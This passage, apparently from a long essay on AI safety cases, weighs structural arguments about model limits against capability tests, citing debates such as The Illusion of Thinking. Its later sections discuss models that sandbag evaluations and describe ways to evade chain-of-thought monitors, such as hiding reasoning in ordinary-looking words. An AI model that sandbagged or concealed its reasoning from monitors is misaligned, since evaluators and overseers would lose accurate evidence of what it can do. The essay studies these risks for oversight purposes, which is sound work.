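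Dziri and colleagues were more cautious than many accounts of their work suggest. They wrote that transformers "could be inherently limited" when used off the shelf, noted that their budget had limited the experiments, and recommended adding planning modules and methods for repeatedly refining answers. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought in which they check and revise their work. This is close to what the paper recommended, although the checking and revising happen inside the same type of network.

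### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made a similar argument about models trained to write long chains of thought. They gave such models four kinds of puzzle, each of which gets harder as it gets larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves.

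In "The Illusion of Thinking", reasoning models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles got larger. On the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, despite having plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The paper suggests that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

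*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that the test had two faults. First, at about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution takes 82,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. The second fault was in River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain rules. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had failed at an impossible task.

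Shojaee and colleagues removed both kinds of case from a revised version, but pointed out that most of the collapse remained. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before any model reached its token limit. In River Crossing, performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Random token sampling was not the main cause either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly sooner without it.

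A replication supports parts of both positions. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. It still began to fail at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that two other models collapsed at roughly seven or eight disks. But on solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the size of the puzzle was a poor guide to its difficulty.

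The finding that these models could not reliably write out a few hundred moves therefore held. The broader conclusion about reasoning did not follow, because a model could also solve the puzzle by writing a program. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all of their attempts were correct and took under 5,000 tokens, although there were few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study the reasoning itself, much as a teacher may want a student to do an integral by hand. That aim is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but a claim that a model can't do a task has to cover every route within the budget $R$, including writing a program. Marcus, who welcomed the Apple paper, accepted that many people fail with eight disks and that models can sometimes make up for their weaknesses by writing code.

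Models can even solve the puzzle move by move if something corrects their errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that got all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk puzzle right. It gives each move to separate short runs of a model and lets them vote. Suppose each run is right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and voting continues until one answer leads by four votes. The chance that a wrong move wins is at most

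$$\frac{1}{1+99^4}\approx 10^{-8}$$

so the whole solution has about a 99% chance of being free of errors. Without voting, the chance would be $0.99^{1{,}048{,}575}$, which is effectively zero. The paper agrees with the sceptics that a single model that has to get every step right will almost surely fail in the end. Their bridging premise failed because a system built from the same models doesn't have to rely on a single run.

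### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests François Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles puzzles unlike any it has seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks as easy for people and hard for AI. Each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public with no special training. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%.

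| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | leading models | under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the first perfect score. ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% appears in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

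OpenAI found in July that two changes to the standard setup tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model selects, while OpenAI's also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's settings. Much of the early failure therefore came from the software's limits on what the model could retain.

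The setup does not explain all the progress, because scores with the standard setup rose by more than 60 points in six months. OpenAI's models were also not the only ones to improve. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private test rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Someone who concluded from the March scores that language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game would have been wrong by September.

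### What the sceptics got right

Many of the claims were true of the systems available then. GPT-2 still can't reliably add three and five, and the models Apple tested still make mistakes on long Tower of Hanoi solutions. Most of the claims that proved wrong extended a result about one model to a whole class of models, such as "neural networks" or "any pure LM".

Some sceptics also said what would have to change, and developers then made similar changes. The methods Dziri and colleagues recommended are one example. Marcus has also long argued for combining neural networks with conventional programs, and current agents routinely write and run code. Developers did not adopt LeCun's preferred redesign, which predicts abstract representations instead of tokens, but they have greatly changed how they train and use language models since his lecture.

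Several structural claims have held:

| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A single-layer perceptron cannot compute XOR | Networks with more layers |
| An ordinary transformer performs a fixed number of sequential steps per token | Writing more tokens |
| A decoder with a fixed number of layers cannot compose that many functions once the tables are large enough | Writing intermediate results, or adding a layer |
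| A model cannot reliably state a long random secret that nothing in its weights or input reveals | Giving it the secret |
| A process in which every step risks an error and nothing corrects it almost surely fails if it is long enough | Checking and voting |

All of these claims are narrow. Each rests on a property that directly limits the computation or the information available, and none is about intelligence or reasoning in general.

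### Why the record gives no failure rate

People retell the famous failures of structural arguments because they are surprising, so counting these cases would overstate how often such arguments fail. People rarely write about the correct ones, such as the argument that a model without a network connection cannot send an email, or that GPT-2 cannot recognise speech.

Suppose researchers made 100 structural claims and 90 were right, a failure rate of 10%. If people remember all ten failures but only one in twenty of the successes, failures make up roughly 69% of the about 14 or 15 claims they remember. The cases here are also mostly broad claims about neural networks, made during decades in which those networks improved enormously. A claim about one frozen model would probably hold up better.

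Estimating how often these claims fail would require recording them before anyone knows the outcome, along with the system, the task, the budget and the date for checking. Gao's prediction about reasoning without a chain of thought came unusually close, because it included a deadline and test questions. A large collection of such predictions from developers' safety cases would be much better evidence than a list of famous mistakes.

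### Five ways the arguments fail

The record is more useful for showing how structural arguments go wrong. Some cases belong in more than one row.

| What went wrong | Examples | Check to make |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem was true, but the system changed | Minsky and Papert; Marcus's copying network | Does the theorem cover the system people will actually use? |
| Someone extended a toy or worst-case result too far | VC dimension; GPT-3 and multiplication | Is there evidence that the result applies at this scale, on this data and with other training methods? |
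| There was another route to the task | LeCun; *The Illusion of Thinking*; *Hallucination Stations* | Could the system check its work, write a program or use several runs? |
| The data taught more than expected | Bender and Koller on arithmetic | Could the system infer the missing skill from what remains? |
| The test was faulty | River Crossing with six pairs; early ARC-AGI-3 scores | Is the task solvable, and does the setup let the system use what it can do? |

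The third premise failed in the first row, and the bridging premise failed in the next three. A faulty test removes evidence that people had relied on for the bridging premise, but it doesn't make the premise false.

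## Weighing structural evidence and test results together

Anyone who accepts a structural argument still has to ask how likely it is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made this point about scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. With $X$ for the disaster and $A$ for the argument being sound, the full probability is

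$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. A more precise calculation of the risk when the argument is sound would make almost no difference to the total.

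A structural argument for inability is the extreme case, in which $P(X\mid A)$ is zero. If $X$ now means that the model has the dangerous ability, only the second term is left:

$$P(X)=P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

Ord and colleagues think $P(X\mid\neg A)$ is usually the hardest part to estimate. For an AI model, tests can help estimate it, because a test result is evidence about the ability even if the structural argument is worthless.

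### How often careful arguments are wrong

Published arguments contain serious errors fairly often. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never bad enough to retract. Errors also occur when the stakes are high, as in the argument that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, could not destroy the Earth. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found that the argument used the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The corrected risk was still tiny.

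Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument into three parts, which are whether the background theory is adequate ($T$), whether the model built on it is adequate ($M$), and whether the calculations are correct ($C$):

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

An argument from depth relies on a theory (circuit complexity, with its unproved conjectures), a model (the idealised transformer that stands in for the real system) and a calculation (the count of steps). The model seems to deserve the most doubt, since several past claims of impossibility applied a correct theorem to systems it did not describe. If the three parts have probabilities of 95%, 85% and 99% of being correct, the argument has about an 80% chance of being sound.

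### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Before seeing any evidence, evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. A capable model that tries its best fails their test 10% of the time, and an incapable one always fails. The model fails. The chance that it has the ability falls to

$$\frac{0.3\times0.1}{0.3\times0.1+0.7}\approx4\%$$

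Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable model would sandbag, or fail on purpose. A capable model then fails 28% of the time (20%, plus a tenth of the other 80%), and the chance that this model has the ability after one failed test is about 11%. Most of that 11% is the chance that the model is sandbagging, so a second failed test would lower it only to about 8%.

The developer also has a structural argument, with an 80% chance of being sound, that would rule out the ability if it is. By the formula from Ord and colleagues, the chance falls to

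$$0.8\times0+0.2\times0.107\approx2\%$$

This calculation assumes that the 80% was judged with the test result already known. It also assumes that if the argument is unsound, the chance that the model has the ability returns to the test's 11%. Some flaws would raise it further. If the argument was that a filter had removed all the relevant training data, but the filter missed a textbook, the chance might be 50%. The overall chance would then be 10%, barely lower than the 11% from the test alone.

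Even a 2% chance that the model has the ability is far too high for a safety case to rest on alone. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues limits the chance of a mass-casualty event to one in ten million a year. To meet that limit, the developer would also have to show that a model with the ability has less than about a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing such an event each year.

### Assumptions that both lines of evidence share

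The fall to 2% holds only if the test and the structural argument fail independently. Often they don't, because one of the argument's premises may have come from a behavioural test.

Suppose the developer's evidence that the filter worked is that the model failed a quiz on the withheld subject. A model that sandbags on the main test would presumably sandbag on the quiz too. The argument then keeps its 80% chance of being sound if the model is not sandbagging, but has no chance if it is. After the failed test, there is a 7.7% chance that the model is capable and sandbagging. If it isn't sandbagging, there is a 3.3% chance that it is capable. The total is

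$$0.077+0.923\times0.2\times0.033\approx8\%$$

The argument's overall chance of being sound has dropped only from 80% to 74%, but the chance that the model has the ability is about four times as high because the argument now fails in the same cases as the test.

The difference grows with the chance of sandbagging:

| Chance that a capable model sandbags | Failed test alone | With an independent structural argument | With an argument that sandbagging would undermine |
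|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 19.1% | 3.8% | 17.7% |

Engineers who certify conventional software face the same problem. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes two ways to combine evidence. If two lines of evidence are independent, we can multiply their doubts together, which in this example gives 11% × 20%, or about 2%. If one line covers only what the other already covers, the doubt stays at 11%, that of the stronger line.

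Bloomfield and Rushby's own example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Someone who is 95% confident from testing and 90% confident from analysing the code without running it can be 99.5% confident overall, if the two methods are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90%, the confidence that the methods are independent, and get 89.5%. That seems too low, because testing alone gives 95%, and the test results still count as evidence if the methods overlap. Using 95% for the case where the methods are not independent gives about 99% overall. The same correction applied to the AI example, with 90% confidence in independence, gives a 3% chance that the model has the ability.

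*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this overlap by combining a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification with thousands of tests that found no failures. The proof is no use if the specification is wrong, nor are the tests if the procedure for judging each output is wrong. Someone who misunderstood the specification may well misjudge the outputs too. With one set of invented but plausible numbers, the proof and the tests each left 12% doubt on their own and 4.5% together. Multiplying the doubts, as if they were independent, would have given 1.4%. With another set, adding the proof to the tests reduced the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

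In the same model, good results could lower confidence. For one choice of prior beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the program from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run was more likely with a faulty judging procedure than with a good program. Littlewood and Wright don't say whether this happens with real experts, but evaluators of AI models should expect something similar. If a large model fails every question on a dangerous subject, including some that much weaker models get right, sandbagging or a broken test is a better explanation than inability.

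### What each kind of evidence does better

Developers can assess a structural claim before they train anything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed upper bounds on opaque serial depth, the longest computation a system can perform between readable steps. These bounds work for proposed architectures as well as existing ones, so a developer can reject a design before spending much on it. Testing requires a trained model, which the developer has already paid for and wants to use. Inspecting a design also doesn't depend on the model performing as well as it can.

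On the other hand, only a test measures the task people are worried about. OpenAI said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But as Sheffield and colleagues point out, OpenAI also found in its own measurements that the model's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. They think greater depth may have contributed, although the cause is unclear. Nobody could have worked out the size of that decline from the statement about depth, even though the statement was true.

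Tests can also expose a false premise that no one thought to question. A reviewer can check every step from "the system has no internet access" to "the system cannot send data out" without noticing that someone left a connection open.

### Using one to check the other

Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of a rare disaster against smaller, more common events that the same reasoning predicts. Evaluators can similarly check a claimed limit on a model by looking for the smallest violation. One trivial success at something the limit rules out refutes the claim, so they don't need to attempt the dangerous task.

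| Claimed limit | A small violation to look for |
|---|---|
| No network connection | One message that reaches an outside server |
| No memory between sessions | A random number repeated from an earlier session |
| No knowledge of a filtered subject | One fact that appeared only in the deleted documents |
| At most two lookups without writing | Three-lookup questions answered better than chance |

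Such a check can be far more informative than another attempt at the main test. In the worked example, suppose a search for small violations would find one 90% of the time if the structural argument were unsound. If the search finds none, the chance that the argument is unsound falls from 20% to about 2.4%, and the chance that the model has the ability falls from 2.1% to 0.3%. A second failure on the main test would have reduced the chance that the model has the ability only to 1.6%.

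This works only if the model can't hide the violation. If a sandbagging model could also pass the check by holding back, the chance would fall only to 1.9%. An engineer can test the network connection without involving the model. Checking for missing knowledge is harder, but evaluators can fine-tune the model on a little of the subject and see whether it recovers the rest suspiciously fast.

Evaluators can also design a test for the case in which the structural argument is wrong. Physicists did something like this when they analyzed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They then argued that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that if charged black holes were dangerous, cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones here. Finally, in case both arguments failed, they used the long lives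 of white dwarfs and neutron stars to show that neutral, stable black holes would grow too slowly to matter. Similarly, if an AI system has no internet access, evaluators can give a copy access to a simulated internet and test whether it can do the task. If it still fails, the developer no longer has to rely only on the missing connection.

Structural facts can also help evaluators interpret a failed test. If depth is what limits a model, its accuracy should fall as problems require more steps in a row, whatever the topic. Evaluators can pair each dangerous problem with a harmless one that requires the same number of steps. A model that solves the harmless problems but fails the dangerous ones isn't limited by depth, so its failures need another explanation, such as missing knowledge, refusal or sandbagging.

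### What companies disclose about architecture

Outsiders can do little to weigh structural evidence alongside test results without knowing how a model is built, and the largest developers mostly don't tell them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, a category that includes size and architecture.

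Astra's looped design became public through a press report. Kahn (2026) describes the dispute that followed in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. OpenAI's researchers said they had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning stayed legible, and promised more details later. Several critics were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications".

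A week later came Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). It asks AI companies for three things:

1. Regular reports, verified by outsiders, of how much reasoning or communication between models their architectures allow without readable text. Opaque serial depth would be the default measure.
2. Evidence of how well people can monitor the models in practice, with outside experts who see the unredacted results and run experiments of their own.
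3. A published policy on which architectures the company considers risky, what evidence would show that one is acceptable, and how it weighs performance against the ability to monitor.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public one from six months earlier, including research prototypes the company never plans to release. Otherwise, a company could develop a much deeper design for a long time before anyone outside knew.

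The first request is for structural evidence and the second is for test results. One test Redwood Research suggests has a model do an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a harmful side task, with a monitor reading its chain of thought. Evaluators would first just ask the model to avoid getting caught, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research says some training is necessary in case the model is sandbagging. The test directly checks the claim that a model has to write its plans down.

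### Intrinsic limits in safety-case guidance

Safety cases already include architectural facts, but often only to describe the model. In the sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the section on scope describes the architecture, while the argument that the model lacks dangerous capabilities relies on evaluations.

In a 2026 set of templates, Lee and colleagues separate limits that come from controls, such as blocked tools, missing network access or text-only input, from limits inside the model, such as not knowing a subject or having no goals that last beyond a session. For both kinds, they call for an inspection of the mechanism or tests by people trying to break the limit. Past structural arguments support their further point that deductive arguments need stable premises and are rarely enough for behaviour that emerges from training.

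However, their treatment of intrinsic limits has a serious weakness because it counts trained refusal as one. Their example of an intrinsic argument concludes that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", and the support they give is that the model refused in the scenarios people tested. A little fine-tuning can remove refusals, so refusals in testing can't support a conclusion about every possible modification. A developer who used this template would be presenting a test result as a structural argument.

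In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues also found that many versions of safety cases don't say whether their pieces of evidence are independent. In the worked example, that omission accounts for the difference between 2% and 8%. A developer can easily fix it by listing the evidence for each structural premise and whether a sandbagging model could have produced the same evidence.

### Secrecy, gaming and made-up numbers

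Companies have commercial reasons to keep their architectures secret. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped transformers can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and a company that gets such a design to work will not want to explain it to competitors. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this. It also suggests ways to reveal less. A company could publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, and outside reviewers could verify the figure without seeing the design by interviewing employees and giving them a confidential way to report false statements. This check is weaker than reading the code, since employees can be mistaken or afraid to speak, but it is much better than an unverified post by an executive.

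A published measure also gives companies a reason to improve the number without improving what it stands for. For instance, a company could train a model to encode its internal vectors as ordinary-looking words, so that hidden reasoning counted as readable text. Sheffield and colleagues wrote their definition to exclude this and several similar tricks, but others remain possible. Training a model to do several steps of reasoning in one pass reduces how much of the reasoning appears in the text without changing the model's depth. A shallow model could learn from the outputs of a deep one and pick up skills it would not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought. Models that share parts of their internal memory can communicate without words while adding little to the measured depth.

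Redwood Research suggests asking for other evidence as well, such as a comparison of how much a new method improves a model's answers without a chain of thought and how much it improves the model overall. If the answers without a chain of thought improve unusually fast while depth stays the same, depth is an incomplete measure of what the model can do without one. A company would find it harder to game both measures than one, though a sandbagging model could still lower its scores without a chain of thought.

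Critics say that putting numbers on safety arguments creates false precision. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this danger and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on calculated risks while engineers had serious doubts about the seals. They recommend checking the logic of an argument first, then using numbers to see which doubts matter most. The worked example is useful in the same way, although its 20% sandbagging rate is only an assumption. If the prior chance of the ability were 60% instead of 30%, the failed test would reduce it to about 30%. An independent structural argument would still reduce it further to 6%, while one that sandbagging could undermine would reduce it only to about 23%. A developer who can fund one more experiment should therefore probably test whether the structural premise holds when the model is not cooperating.
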